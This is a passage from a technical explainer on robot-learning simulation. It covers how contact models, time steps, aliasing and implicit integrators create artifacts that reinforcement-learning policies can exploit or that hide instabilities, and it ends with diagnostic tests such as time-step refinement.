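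Castro and colleagues measured this effect in 2023 by simulating a 1 kg box on a conveyor belt that moved back and forth once a second. With 10 ms steps, the SAP and Similar contact models made the box move vertically and the load on it fluctuate while it slid, and the load spiked when the box began to stick. With the Lagged model, the load stayed equal to the box's weight. SAP's error also stopped shrinking at the smallest time step. The researchers acknowledge that a steady load favors Lagged, because that model uses the load from the previous step.

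If both strokes are equally fast, these load changes cancel out and produce no thrust. But if one stroke is faster, the two strokes carry different loads, and the robot gets this load pattern without shifting its weight.

MuJoCo's developers argue that the deviation makes soft contacts more realistic, because a body resting in a soft surface should rise a little when something pushes it sideways. The 2021 paper on SAP adds that the approximation is exact for contacts that stick, and that robots usually slide slowly. These are good reasons to accept gliding in a simulation of a firm grasp, but they are much weaker when a policy can choose how fast to slide its feet.

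### Telling a real vibrating gait from a false one

Vibration can also move things in reality. Factories use vibrating tracks to feed small parts into machines. A bristle robot, such as a toothbrush head with a phone's vibration motor on top, moves across a table because its slanted bristles bend more easily in one direction than in the other.

Abrupt commands alone aren't evidence of a simulation error. When force is limited, the fastest way to move a cart between two points, starting and ending at rest, is to push at full force for the first half of the distance and brake at full force for the second. Optimal control often switches between extremes like this when the force enters the equations linearly and the score doesn't penalize effort.

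A researcher can distinguish a real gait from an artifact by seeing how the thrust responds to changes in the simulator. The test is to replay the same commands at the same times, with T unchanged, and vary one numerical setting at a time.

| Source of the thrust | Response to a smaller h | Other change that reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Real vibration drive | Settles at a value other than zero | None of those below |
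| Load read one step late | Fades in proportion to h | Using the current load |
| Smoothed friction | Remains | A lower smoothing speed |
| Gliding | Fades, or levels off if damping contributes | A solver without gliding |
| Solver stopped early | May fade, with no guarantee | More passes |

The comparison should use the mean thrust over many strokes, since small differences in contact timing can make individual paths diverge. A single rerun at a smaller time step h isn't enough, because creep and the damping part of gliding would both pass that test.

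The researcher can check for a late load without a rerun. The simulator can record each foot's load and sliding direction, and a short program can calculate the friction that Coulomb's law gives for the load at that moment. For the false gait at h = 5 ms, this gives a mean thrust of zero, while the engine applied 1.25 N. The comparison works only while the foot slides, because the law doesn't determine the friction on a foot that sticks.

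A gait that passes all these checks solves the simulated equations, but the real ground may behave differently. Motion on real bristles also depends on stiffness and damping, so changing those properties to remove an artifact may also destroy a real gait.

Castro and colleagues used prescribed motions in their tests, so the results measure the errors but don't show a policy exploiting them. Gliding or creep could explain why the jittering robot of Lupu and colleagues slid along the ground, since both can depend on the contact settings that the researchers adjusted to stop the sliding.

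## What goes wrong when a policy oscillates at its own control rate?

A policy sends one command per control period T, so the fastest vibration it can command reverses with every command. At 50 commands a second (T = 20 ms), this vibration repeats every 40 ms, or 25 times a second. If a simulator computes the robot's response to the vibration wrongly or leaves out part of the response, a policy can score well with commands that no real machine could follow.

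### What the samples can represent

A command that jumps between +1 and −1 every 20 ms is a square wave, which is a sum of smooth vibrations:

(4/π)·[sin(2π·25t) + ⅓·sin(2π·75t) + ⅕·sin(2π·125t) + …]

The 25 Hz command therefore also pushes the robot at 75 Hz with a third of the strength and at 125 Hz with a fifth.

Samples can represent a vibration only up to half the sampling rate, because each cycle needs at least two samples to show a rise and a fall. With h = 5 ms, the engine computes 200 states per second, so its limit is 100 Hz. The 125 Hz part of the command completes five eighths of a cycle between steps, and its samples are identical to those of a 75 Hz vibration. When samples are too far apart, a fast oscillation appears as a slower one, which engineers call aliasing. All the parts of the command above 100 Hz alias to lower frequencies, which makes the 75 Hz part of the sampled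 command 28% too strong.

The computed motion becomes inaccurate well below 100 Hz. Under semi-implicit Euler with a 5 ms step, a joint that should vibrate at 50 Hz vibrates at 57.5 Hz. If an undamped joint's natural frequency is above 64 Hz, the time step exceeds the stability limit of 2/ω and the computed motion grows without bound.

A policy that reads the state 50 times a second has an even lower limit of 25 Hz. Suppose a robot's leg vibrates at 60 Hz. It completes 1.2 cycles between readings, so the policy receives the same numbers as it would from a 10 Hz vibration, which completes 0.2 cycles. The policy may then send 10 Hz corrections for a motion that isn't happening. A vibration at exactly 50 Hz looks like a constant offset. Filtering out everything above 25 Hz before the policy reads the sensor prevents these errors but adds some delay.

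### Why policies learn to switch

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, derive the full-force switching of the earlier cart example from optimal control theory. When effort costs nothing and the command a, between −1 and 1, affects the motion linearly, the best command at each instant is the one that maximizes

p·g·a

where g describes how the command changes the state and p describes how much that change is worth. This is a straight line in a, so its maximum lies at one end of the range. A cost proportional to a² bends the line and allows a maximum in between.

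When p·g stays at zero, the expression no longer determines a best command. The ideal controller may then have to switch infinitely often in a finite time, which control theorists call chattering. The closest a policy with control period T can come to this is reversing its command at every decision.

To test how much learned policies depend on intermediate commands, Seyde and colleagues restricted them to the two extreme commands for each motor. Across four learning algorithms on standard simulated tasks, the restricted policies generally performed about as well as ordinary ones. Ordinary policies also tended to settle on extreme commands.

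Policies can learn to oscillate without complicated physics. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) built a one-dimensional task in which the ideal command equals the distance to the goal. The policies still learned to act almost like an on-off switch and oscillated around the goal.

The vibration is also hard to notice because it barely moves the simulated body. If a motor accelerates a joint at 100 rad/s² and reverses every 20 ms, the joint swings only about 0.3° to either side. A reward for speed or accuracy hardly changes, although the motor is working at full force throughout.

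### What real machines add

A real joint is slightly flexible because its gears, belts and shafts twist under load. Suppose this flexibility makes a robot's arm resonate at 75 Hz, and the arm has 5% of the minimum damping needed to prevent oscillation. The resonance amplifies the 75 Hz part of the square wave ten times, so the arm moves about three times as far at 75 Hz as at 25 Hz. Gears usually have some play too, so their teeth strike each other at every reversal.

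Motors respond with a delay and have limited speed. A motor that follows slow commands well may reproduce only a fraction of the motion commanded at 25 Hz. In water, a fast-moving fin sheds vortices and has to accelerate the surrounding fluid, so the force on it depends on its earlier motion as well as its current speed.

If the simulator's equations leave these effects out, a reward calculated from the simulated state can't penalize them. Simulators leave them out partly because modeling them requires a short time step. Under semi-implicit Euler, a 75 Hz joint spring needs h below 4.2 ms to remain stable and about 1 ms to vibrate within 1% of the right frequency.

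The robotic fish in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, which settled on a fast flutter in simulation, shows how this gap affects learning. Its water model calculates thrust only from the square of the tail's current speed. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* fitted the model to strokes between 1 and 4 Hz, but a policy that commanded the motor directly, 50 times a second, could produce strokes outside that range.

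They compared this policy with one that set the parameters of a trajectory generator, a program that produces a smooth rhythmic stroke with a fixed maximum frequency. In simulation, 97% of the power in the tail's velocity was below 4 Hz with the generator, compared with 44% under direct control. The direct policy commanded a rapid oscillation that the motor did not reproduce.

The real motor would have had even more trouble. The researchers measured it only after the swimming tests and found a delay of about 14 ms and a top speed of around 5 rad/s. At that speed, the shaft can swing at most 1.8° to either side in a 25 Hz oscillation, compared with 35° at 1.3 Hz, the rate the real fish swam at. The motor model used in training had no delay and was about 150 times as stiff.

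The fish with the trajectory generator swam to within 20 cm of 13 of 22 fixed targets in an outdoor pool. But the researchers never ran the direct policy on the real fish, so the study doesn't show that it would have failed. They also trained the policies with different motor and water models, so the percentages don't come from a controlled comparison.

### Jitter on a real arm

Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) tested vibration on hardware in *Tune to Learn*. Their policies chose target angles for a seven-joint Franka arm, and a lower-level controller drove each joint toward its target like a damped spring, with stiffness and damping set by the controller's gains. The researchers tried 49 combinations of gains. For each one, they moved the real arm along a slow sine wave, adjusted the simulator until it matched the arm's motion, trained reaching policies in the simulator, and ran them on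 the arm.

Stiff, heavily damped gains matched the sine wave most closely, with less than a tenth of the error of the other settings, but they transferred worst. On one reaching task, the average difference between the simulated and real motion was 0.043, compared with 0.010 for the other gains. The main failure was high-frequency oscillation. The low-level controller was stable under smooth commands, and the oscillation appeared only when a policy was in the loop.

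Bronars and colleagues suggest that the high damping suppressed joint flexibility and transmission effects during the matching stage, which made the simulator look accurate. A stiff controller then turned small differences between the simulated and real joint angles into large torques. The sine wave was also a weak test because it moved the arm at half a cycle per second or less, far below the frequencies at which a policy can jitter.

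The researchers then trained new policies at other control rates. They counted a run as a jitter failure if a joint's speed still varied by more than 0.04 rad/s in the last two seconds. Across all the gain settings, 21.8% of runs failed at 100 decisions a second and 5.0% at 10, with the steepest drop between 50 and 20.

The 10 ms physics step may also have contributed. The real arm's controller ran 1,000 times a second, and the researchers acknowledge that this difference added to the mismatch. At 100 decisions a second, T equals h, so a command that reverses at every decision oscillates at 50 Hz, the simulator's sampling limit. *Effective Parameters, Real Behavior* (2026) derives a related error, in which a simulated joint behaves as if it had less damping than its setting, by an amount proportional to its stiffness and to h. Refitting the damping can compensate for this. Bronars and colleagues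 kept h fixed, so their results can't be used to separate time-step error from missing dynamics.

### What happens between decisions

A zero-order hold can also cause vibration even with perfect physics. Suppose a policy tries to damp a leg by commanding a torque that opposes its current speed. In continuous time, the speed would decay smoothly at a rate r, the strength of the damping divided by the leg's inertia. If the policy holds each torque constant for a time T, each decision instead multiplies the speed by 1 − rT. Explicit Euler gives the same formula, but here it describes the real robot.

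With T = 5 ms and r = 350 per second, the factor is −0.75. The leg reverses at every decision, but the vibration dies out. If the real leg has 20% less inertia than the simulated one, r rises to about 440 and the factor becomes −1.19, so the vibration grows by 19% every 5 ms. A policy can therefore look safe in simulation while being close to instability.

In *Very High Frequency Interpolation for Direct Torque Control*, Kourdis, Stępień and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by adding feedback between decisions. They fixed the body of a small two-legged robot in place and trained a policy to move one of its feet in a circle. The policy calculated torques 200 times a second. When the motors held each torque constant until the next one, the leg vibrated too much for practical use.

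The researchers then calculated how much a small change in each joint's position or speed would change each of the policy's torques. The robot's computer sent these sensitivities to the motor boards, which used them to update the torques up to 40,000 times a second, or 200 times per decision, and the vibration stopped. In the example above, each update would multiply the speed by 0.99, so it would decay smoothly.

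This is good evidence that holding the command caused the vibration, because the policy stayed the same and only the feedback between its decisions changed. But the experiments are preliminary. Kourdis and colleagues haven't tested walking, and a correction based on small changes may be wrong when a foot strikes the ground partway through a control period. The method also required special motor boards that share the whole robot's state.

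### Lower rates, filters and structured gaits

The simplest remedy is a longer control period. At 10 decisions a second, the fastest oscillation a policy can command is a 5 Hz square wave, which a simulator can represent much better and a motor can follow more closely. *Rapidly Learning Soft Robot Control via Implicit Time-Stepping* (2025) cut the control rate for a simulated soft arm from the 3,500 Hz of earlier work to 10 Hz, or 2 Hz for tasks with contact, partly to make transfer to a real robot easier.

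A slower policy also reacts later. In 100 ms, an object moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm. The vibration also depends on more than the control rate. In tests on a real cart that balances a pole, *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) reports that one learned policy oscillated when run at 50 Hz and more strongly at 100 Hz, while a policy trained with an evolutionary method was steady at both rates.

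A low-pass filter lets slow commands through and weakens fast ones. For the simplest type, *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025) gives the remaining fraction of a vibration at frequency f as

f_c / √(f² + f_c²)

where f_c is the filter's cutoff frequency. With a 5 Hz cutoff, 97% of a 1.3 Hz stroke remains, but only 20% of a 25 Hz oscillation. The filter also delays slow commands by about 32 ms, more than one control period at 50 Hz.

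An optimizer can partly get around such a filter by commanding larger or faster oscillations. In the fish study, a direct policy with a filter kept 93% of its velocity power below 4 Hz while swimming forward, but only 68% in episodes where the stroke reversed.

Adding a filter after training is riskier because the policy has learned to control a robot that responds without the filter's delay. When Mysore and colleagues did this in their one-dimensional task, some filters caused overshoot and one caused complete loss of control. Training with the filter avoids this mismatch, but the policy then needs to know its recent commands, and the researchers couldn't get this approach to work on their drone.

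The trajectory generator imposes a stricter limit, because the policy cannot command a frequency above the maximum. But the policy also can't produce motions that don't fit the generator's pattern. The real fish couldn't turn tightly enough to reach any of the four targets placed to its side and slightly behind it. The limit also has to be set correctly. The researchers mistakenly deployed the fish with a 6 Hz maximum instead of the 4 Hz used in training, which made every commanded frequency 1.5 times too high.

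### Penalties on abrupt commands

Researchers can train the policy to produce smooth commands, as an alternative to limiting its output. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the command changes between decisions. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (Xie, Karol and Hodgins, 2026) compares this method with penalties on how much the policy's commands change when its inputs change slightly.

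The simulated human had to imitate recorded motions and chose its commands 30 times a second, so they could contain frequencies up to 15 Hz. The table shows how much of the commands' energy was above 10 Hz, roughly the limit of human control, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Walking | Backflip | Table tennis footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 8.8% | 26.6% | 27.1% |
| Reward penalty on changes, weight 0.1 | 5.5% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
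| Reward penalty on changes, weight 1 | 1.5% | not learned | 0.5% |
| Sensitivity penalty in one sampled direction | 9.5% | 33.5% | 21.0% |
| Full sensitivity penalty, ordinary network | 2.1% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Full sensitivity penalty, linear policy | 0.9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |

The reward penalty works, but its best weight depends on the task. A weight of 1 gave the smoothest footwork but made the backflip impossible to learn. Seyde and colleagues found a similar problem in tasks that give a reward only near the goal. With a penalty on commands, ordinary policies learned to reduce that penalty and stopped exploring, so they never found the reward.

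The full sensitivity penalty needed no tuning for each task, but with an ordinary network, each training iteration took about 1.5 times as long and training needed almost twice as many iterations. Xie and colleagues avoided most of this computation with a policy whose commands are a linear function of the robot's state at each moment of a recorded motion. Their method can only imitate such recordings.

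A policy with low sensitivity can still produce abrupt commands if the state changes quickly, as it does in a backflip. The command's rate of change is roughly the policy's sensitivity multiplied by the state's rate of change. Xie and colleagues suggest this as a reason their penalty was less effective for backflips.

Mysore and colleagues had combined both ideas in CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), which penalizes differences between commands in consecutive states and between commands in similar states. The penalty acts directly on the network during training and does not change the reward. A real drone drew 22.87 A on average with the best earlier learned controller and 4.86 A with CAPS controllers, but the average error in its rotation rate rose from 5.19 to 9.28 degrees per second.

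A more recent comparison suggests that penalizing differences between consecutive commands may be enough. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces CATS, which uses only that part of CAPS and gradually increases its weight during training, so the policy can find a successful behavior before it has to become smooth. Across five simulated tasks and two learning algorithms, CATS lowered a score for high-frequency commands by 63% on average and added about 20% to training time. It generally preserved rewards better than five alternatives, but the comparison somewhat favors CATS because the researchers tuned only CATS and one competitor for these tasks and took the other four methods' settings from an earlier paper.

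They also tested three methods on a real Franka arm that had to hold its gripper near a target for one second.

| Method | Within 10 cm, simulation | Within 10 cm, real arm | Within 5 cm, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 100% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| CAPS | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
| CATS | 100% | 72.2% | 16.7% |

In simulation, all three methods had perfect success rates by the 10 cm standard, even though the unsmoothed policy's commands were already oscillating. Smoothing removed most of the oscillation on the real arm, but the low success rates at 5 cm suggest that other errors remained.

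### Randomized timing

Varying T at random during training would make it harder for a policy to depend on a regular rhythm. If each decision came up to 3 ms early or late, for example, the commands would fall out of step with a 75 Hz vibration, whose cycle lasts only 13 ms. The policy would also have to work when the timing was least favorable, so it would probably become more cautious.

The studies above offer only indirect evidence about what a policy would learn under irregular timing. Seyde and colleagues tested policies in simulation with lower control rates and with delayed or missing sensor readings, but only after training. Policies restricted to extreme commands coped about as well as ordinary ones, and penalties on commands made the policies only slightly more robust. Bronars and colleagues did randomize their simulator during training, and the arm still oscillated, but they varied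 physical parameters by up to 10% and not the timing.

### Why learning gets harder as T shrinks

A very short control period lets the policy react sooner and reduces the delay from holding a command, but it also makes learning harder. *ACERAC* (Łyskawa and Wawrzyński, 2021) gives three reasons.

A single command has less effect when T is shorter. If T falls from 20 to 2 ms, a given force changes a joint's speed by a tenth as much during one period, and its position by a hundredth as much. Many algorithms learn by estimating the future reward for each possible command, and these estimates become almost identical as T shrinks. Łyskawa and Wawrzyński cite a 2019 proof that this approach stops working when T is short enough.

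Shortening T also puts more decisions between an action and its reward. An algorithm that discounts future rewards by 1% per decision looks about 100 decisions ahead. If T is ten times shorter, it has to look about 1,000 decisions ahead to cover the same amount of time, which tends to make learning less stable.

A shorter T also makes exploration less effective. Algorithms usually add independent random noise to each command to discover better behavior. Over a fixed time, the net change in speed from this noise is proportional to √T, because the random pushes largely cancel out. Making T ten times shorter therefore reduces that change by a factor of about 3.2, while jolting the motor more often.

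*ACERAC* addresses this by making each random push resemble the previous one, so that several decisions in a row test the same change. Łyskawa and Wawrzyński compared their algorithm with four others on four simulated walking and running tasks, using the original time intervals and intervals 3 and 10 times shorter. Their algorithm performed best or tied for best in 8 of the 12 cases.

Keeping T several times longer than h, as is usual, can also help. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) runs the physics at 500 Hz for numerical stability but repeats each command for five steps, and reports that the lower policy rate of 100 Hz made learning more efficient and robust.

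A short T also gives the policy less reason to avoid vibration. Mysore and colleagues found that networks seem more prone to abrupt control when they can act much faster than the machine can respond. In the earlier example of a joint that accelerates at 100 rad/s², reversing every 2 ms instead of every 20 ms reduces the swing from 0.3° to 0.003°, so the vibration is even less likely to affect the reward.

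This makes one result from *ACERAC* hard to interpret. With intervals ten times shorter, some policies earned extraordinarily high rewards on three of the four tasks. Łyskawa and Wawrzyński suggest that these tasks require fast reactions. But a policy that acts ten times as often can also vibrate ten times as fast, and rewards alone don't show whether it balances better or has found a new way to exploit the simulator.

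## Can an integrator make an unstable system look stable?

Some integrators remove energy from every vibration. If an integrator removes energy faster than a controller adds it, a vibration that should grow dies out instead. A simulated robot can therefore stand still while the real one shakes, even when the simulator's equations are right. The same mismatch can occur when the equations leave out a flexible gear or a slow motor.

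### A growing vibration that fades

Suppose a servo holds a robot's joint at a target angle with a spring-like torque, but reacts 1.8 ms late. The torque is then based on a position the joint has already left, which has nearly the same effect as an extra push in the direction of motion. If the joint vibrates at ω = 100 radians per second (16 swings a second), the amplitude grows at a rate of σ = 9 per second, which is a factor of e⁹, or about 8,000, every second. A vibration of a hundredth of a degree would reach 81 degrees in one second if nothing else stopped it.

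Growth and vibration fit into a single complex number, λ = σ + iω, and the motion then follows the equation dx/dt = λx. Implicit Euler uses the rate of change at the end of the step:

x(t+h) = x(t) + hλ·x(t+h), so x(t+h) = x(t) / (1 − hλ)

Each step multiplies the vibration by the growth factor 1/(1 − hλ). The computed vibration decays if the absolute value of 1 − hλ is greater than 1, which means (1 − hσ)² + h²ω² > 1, or

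σ < (h/2)·(σ² + ω²)

At h = 2 ms the right-hand side is 10.1 per second. The true growth rate is 9 per second, so the computed vibration decays, and after one second it has 34% of its original amplitude. The computed vibration grows only when h is below 1.8 ms. This threshold equals the servo's delay because implicit Euler takes the spring force from a position one step ahead, which can cancel a delay of up to one step.

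If a vibration has no true growth or decay, implicit Euler divides its energy by 1 + ω²h² at every step, the same factor by which explicit Euler multiplies it. The amplitude decays at a rate of roughly hω²/2. With a 2 ms step, an undamped vibration of the joint would shrink to 1/18,000 of its size in one second. A leg swinging at 5 radians per second would lose only 2.5% in that time, so a user watching the robot walk would see nothing wrong.

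Falling over is much harder to hide. A tipping pole doesn't vibrate, so ω is zero and the computed motion decays only if h is greater than 2/σ. For a pole that tips at a rate of 5 per second, the step would have to be longer than 0.4 s.

An optimizer can make the hidden instability worse by raising the servo's stiffness, because a stiffer servo follows its target more closely and may score better. With the late servo, the true growth rate and the numerical damping both rise in proportion to the stiffness. At h = 2 ms, the simulated joint therefore stays stable as the optimizer raises the stiffness, while a real joint's oscillations would grow faster.

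### Methods that keep the boundary

The trapezoidal rule averages the rates of change at the two ends of the step. Its growth factor is

(1 + hλ/2) / (1 − hλ/2)

This factor's absolute value is greater than 1 when σ is positive and less than 1 when σ is negative, whatever the step size. The rule can get the rate of growth wrong, but it never turns growth into decay. The table compares several methods at h = 2 ms on the joint with the late servo, representing the delay as a push in the direction of motion.

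| Method | Computed growth rate | Amplitude after one second |
|---|---|---|
| Exact motion | 9.0 per second | 8,100 times the original |
| Explicit Euler | 18.4 per second | 97 million times |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 8.8 per second | 6,900 times |
| Semi-implicit Euler, with velocity-dependent forces taken at the end of the step | 9.2 per second | 9,600 times |
| Trapezoidal rule | 8.9 per second | 7,400 times |
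| Implicit Euler | −1.1 per second | 0.34 times |

Semi-implicit Euler, the usual choice in robotics, shows the instability clearly. The fourth method does too, and it resembles what MuJoCo's implicit and implicitfast integrators do for a single joint. An integrator masks the instability when it also uses the spring force from the end of the step.

Tajoli, Tzounas and Hug (2023), in *Mode-Shape Deformation of Power System DAEs by Time-Domain Integration Methods*, describe a family of methods that runs from implicit Euler to the trapezoidal rule. A number θ sets the weight of the rate at the start of the step, from 0 for implicit Euler to 0.5 for the trapezoidal rule. The same algebra as before shows that a method in this family hides growth when

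σ < (1 − 2θ)·(h/2)·(σ² + ω²)

With θ = 0.45, the limit is a tenth of implicit Euler's. Tajoli and colleagues also prove that these methods normally preserve the shape of a vibration, meaning which parts of the system move together and in what proportion. Checking that the right joints move by the right relative amounts would therefore not reveal the false damping.

### What robotics engines do

According to MuJoCo's manual, the example pendulum diverges under Euler and implicitfast, conserves energy well under RK4, and loses energy under the implicit integrator. A likely reason for the loss is the implicit treatment of rotational forces, which pass energy back and forth between the links much as a spring passes it between motion and tension.

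The real pendulum isn't unstable, so the example shows numerical damping but not an integrator hiding an instability. The manual gives no figures for the energy loss, but it reports that RK4 is still clearly better on systems that conserve energy when the single-step methods use a quarter of the time step to equalize computation.

MuJoCo's new discrete integrator comes closer to the example of the late servo. It adds a stiffness term to the inertia that the older implicit methods use, which becomes

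M + hD + h²K

where D measures damping and K measures stiffness. A stiff joint, like a strongly damped one, then behaves as if it were heavier during the step. For the joint in the example, the usual stability limit of 2/ω is 20 ms. At that step the joint acts as if it were five times as heavy, and an undamped vibration loses 80% of its energy per step.

According to the manual, the integrator is only slightly more damped than implicitfast at steps below the limit. That is true of a single step, but the damping compounds. At 2 ms, a tenth of the limit, an undamped vibration of the joint loses about 2% of its amplitude per step, which over 500 steps produces the 18,000-fold reduction calculated earlier.

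The discrete integrator does not treat destabilizing forces this way. Its solver needs D and K to be positive, so it includes an actuator's feedback only where that feedback is stabilizing. It computes a push in the direction of motion explicitly, from the velocity at the start of the step. (The manual gives no such rule for the older implicit integrator.)

This precaution does not prevent masking, because the damping comes from the spring. If the late servo's spring-like part enters K and its push stays explicit, each step multiplies the square of the amplitude by

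(1 + 2hσ) / (1 + h²(σ² + ω²))

This is less than 1 under the same condition as for implicit Euler. At 2 ms, the vibration shrinks to 35% in one second instead of 34%. A learned policy's feedback is always explicit in this sense because the zero-order hold gives the integrator a constant command. A stiff joint elsewhere in the model can still supply the damping that hides the feedback's effect.

CENIC, the error-controlled integrator of Kurtz and Castro, also separates the two kinds of feedback. In one example, a controller drives a pendulum with a torque of −sin(2πs), where s is the turning speed. The torque pulls the speed toward the nearest whole number of radians per second and pushes it away from values halfway between. CENIC handles the pull implicitly and the push explicitly. If the explicit part changes too fast for the current step, error control shortens the step.

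CENIC classifies feedback as stabilizing or destabilizing by calculating how the torque would respond to the speed at the end of the step, and a spring counts as stabilizing in that calculation. Per unit of inertia, the late servo's spring contributes h(σ² + ω²), or 20.2 per second at 2 ms, and the servo's push subtracts 2σ, or 18 per second. The total is positive, so CENIC would classify the servo as stabilizing for a 2 ms step. At 1 ms, the spring contributes only 10.1 per second, so the total is negative and CENIC would classify the servo as destabilizing.

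Error control should detect the mistake if the vibration is large, but it can miss a small one. CENIC compares the positions after one full step with those after two half steps, and accepts the result if they differ by less than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001 radians, a vibration of 0.0001 radians can pass even if the computed motion is completely wrong. If the step is long enough, numerical damping then keeps the vibration too small for error control to detect.

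Kurtz and Castro also tested a version based on the trapezoidal rule. In a simulation of a ball that should bounce forever, this version's energy error fell with the square of the typical step size at each accuracy setting, while the standard version's error fell only in proportion to the step size. They still found the standard version much more effective in practice, partly because it damps very stiff motion better.

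### Hyperstability in power grids

Engineers who simulate power grids call this kind of masking hyperstability. They need to know whether a grid will settle after losing a line or a generator, and they often use implicit methods because grid models are very stiff. *Small-Signal Stability Analysis of Numerical Integration Methods* (Tzounas, Dassios and Milano, 2022) analyzes a standard test grid with three generators, in which the fastest motion decays 50,000 times as quickly as the slowest.

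Tzounas and colleagues measured numerical damping without running a simulation. They calculated the true rate λ of each vibration from the model's equations near its resting state, and then the growth factor that an integrator would give it. They converted that factor back into a rate by taking its logarithm and dividing by the time step h. The difference between the two rates is the integrator's error.

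The grid's dominant vibration has 2.21% of the damping that would just prevent oscillation. With a 50 ms step, implicit Euler raises that figure to about 20.4%, while the trapezoidal rule lowers it by only 0.05 percentage points. After ten seconds, 18% of the real vibration would remain, but less than a millionth of the one computed with implicit Euler would.

This vibration really is stable, so implicit Euler only exaggerates how fast it decays. But by the formula above, the same step would make a vibration of that frequency look stable even if it grew more than fourfold every second. To keep the added damping below one percentage point for all the grid's vibrations, implicit Euler needs a step of 2 ms.

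*Analysis of Backward Euler Method in Presence of Saturation Nonlinearity* (Gangopadhyay and Chaudhuri, 2024) gives an example where the simulation predicts the wrong outcome. (Backward Euler is another name for implicit Euler.) The model is a small grid with one generator and two power converters. Demand at one point rises by half, then returns to normal after either two or four seconds. In the reference run, which used an error-controlled trapezoidal method with a tight tolerance, the grid recovered from the two-second overload, but during the four-second one a converter's internal voltage collapsed after about 2.7 s.

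They then ran implicit Euler with two settings for how readily it lengthened its steps.

| Setting | Two-second overload | Four-second overload |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Recovers | Collapses |
| Implicit Euler, shorter steps | Recovers | Collapses |
| Implicit Euler, longer steps | Recovers | Settles, with no collapse |

With longer steps, the simulation gave the right result for the grid that survived and took 47% of the reference method's computing time, but this did not show that it would detect a collapse. In the other case, it settled at an equilibrium that is unstable in the model's own equations, so the real grid could not have stayed there. Trenchea's *unstable_ode* provides a short program that reproduces this failure with a single equation.

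Gangopadhyay and Chaudhuri also found the opposite error, which they call hyperinstability. When a quantity in the model has reached a limit, such as a converter's maximum current, a long step can make a stable system appear unstable. Robot motors have torque limits, so either error might occur when simulating a controller that pushes its motors to the limit.

### When damping is harmless or useful

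Numerical damping does little harm if only the final resting state matters and the real system would reach that state anyway. Gangopadhyay and Chaudhuri showed this with a single generator that returns to equilibrium from any starting point. Implicit Euler reached the right state from all four starting points they tried and on average took 38% of the reference method's computing time. The same reasoning applies to simulated cloth settling on a table, or to objects coming to rest in a bin before a robot picks them up.

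Numerical damping can also remove an error that the trapezoidal rule introduces. Suppose the physical damping in a stiff contact should make a foot's speed decay at a rate of 100,000 per second, so that the foot stops almost at once. At h = 2 ms, the trapezoidal rule multiplies the speed by −0.98 at each step. The foot reverses direction every 2 ms, and this false vibration takes 70 ms to fall by half. Implicit Euler divides the speed by 201 in the first step. It is L-stable, which means that it suppresses such motion almost completely when the step is long. Tzounas and colleagues mention proposals to replace the trapezoidal rule, or combine it with implicit Euler, for this reason.

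Numerical damping is a poor substitute for joint friction that the model leaves out. Its strength depends on the step size h and on the square of the frequency, so a value that suits one joint will be wrong for another, and it will change whenever the user changes h.

### Comparing growth rates

A researcher can test for masking by measuring how fast a small vibration grows or decays. The test starts with the robot in the state where it appears stable. The researcher gives one joint a slight push, small enough not to make or break any contact, and records the peaks of the resulting vibration. If the peak is A₁ at time t₁ and A₂ at time t₂, the growth rate is

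ln(A₂/A₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The researcher then repeats the test with smaller steps, keeping the control period T the same. For the joint with the late servo, implicit Euler would give these results:

| Time step h | Measured growth rate |
|---|---|
| 2 ms | −1.08 per second |
| 1 ms | 3.98 per second |
| 0.5 ms | 6.50 per second |
| 0.25 ms | 7.75 per second |

The measured rate matters more than whether the vibration still decays. If the true growth rate were 2 per second instead of 9, the measured rates would be −7.9 at 2 ms and −3.0 at 1 ms, and a researcher who checked only for decay would think the system was stable. But the error is nearly proportional to h, so doubling the 1 ms rate and subtracting the 2 ms rate removes most of it. The result is +1.9 per second, which is positive and so reveals the instability.

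A second check is to rerun the simulation with an integrator that adds little or no damping. Semi-implicit Euler works for a simple spring, and RK4 is more accurate for linked, rotating parts. The step h must still be short enough for the fastest vibration in the model, whose angular frequency is ω. If h exceeds 2/ω, semi-implicit Euler makes a stable vibration grow, which could be mistaken for an instability that the first integrator hid. RK4 loses almost no energy while hω is below about 0.5, but at hω = 2 it removes a quarter of the vibration's amplitude at every step. Changing the integrator does not remove any damping in the contact model.

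A researcher can also calculate the growth rates directly from the equations, as in the method of Tzounas and colleagues. This involves approximating the forces as linear around the state where the simulation settled, then calculating λ for each vibration, including the controller's feedback. The derivatives have to come from the continuous equations, because under MuJoCo's discrete integrator the engine's derivatives describe the simulated step. Rates calculated from those would include the same numerical damping that hid the instability.

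## How can a smaller time step show that a result is an artifact?

Growth rates describe only small vibrations around a resting state. To check a whole gait, throw or grasp, a researcher can rerun the same behavior with smaller time steps, which is called the refinement test. As h shrinks, a score that comes from time-step error should shrink with the error, while one that comes from the modeled physics should settle at some value.

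### Running the test

1. Freeze the policy, and switch off learning and random exploration.
2. Keep T, the starting states and all physical properties the same.
3. Run the policy at h, h/2 and h/4.
4. Repeat the run at h/4 with a stricter solver tolerance or more solver passes.
5. Compare the scores, the contact forces and the deepest penetration.

T is easy to change by accident, because many frameworks define it as a number of physics steps per decision. Li and colleagues use four steps per decision for most of their robots, so halving h alone would make the policy act 100 times a second instead of 50. Keeping T at 20 ms requires eight steps per decision at h = 2.5 ms, or sixteen at h = 1.25 ms.

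Reducing the time step h can also change the contact model, because an engine that clears every overlap within one step pushes harder as h shrinks. If the engine lets users set a contact time constant, they should choose a value that it accepts at every step size in the test.

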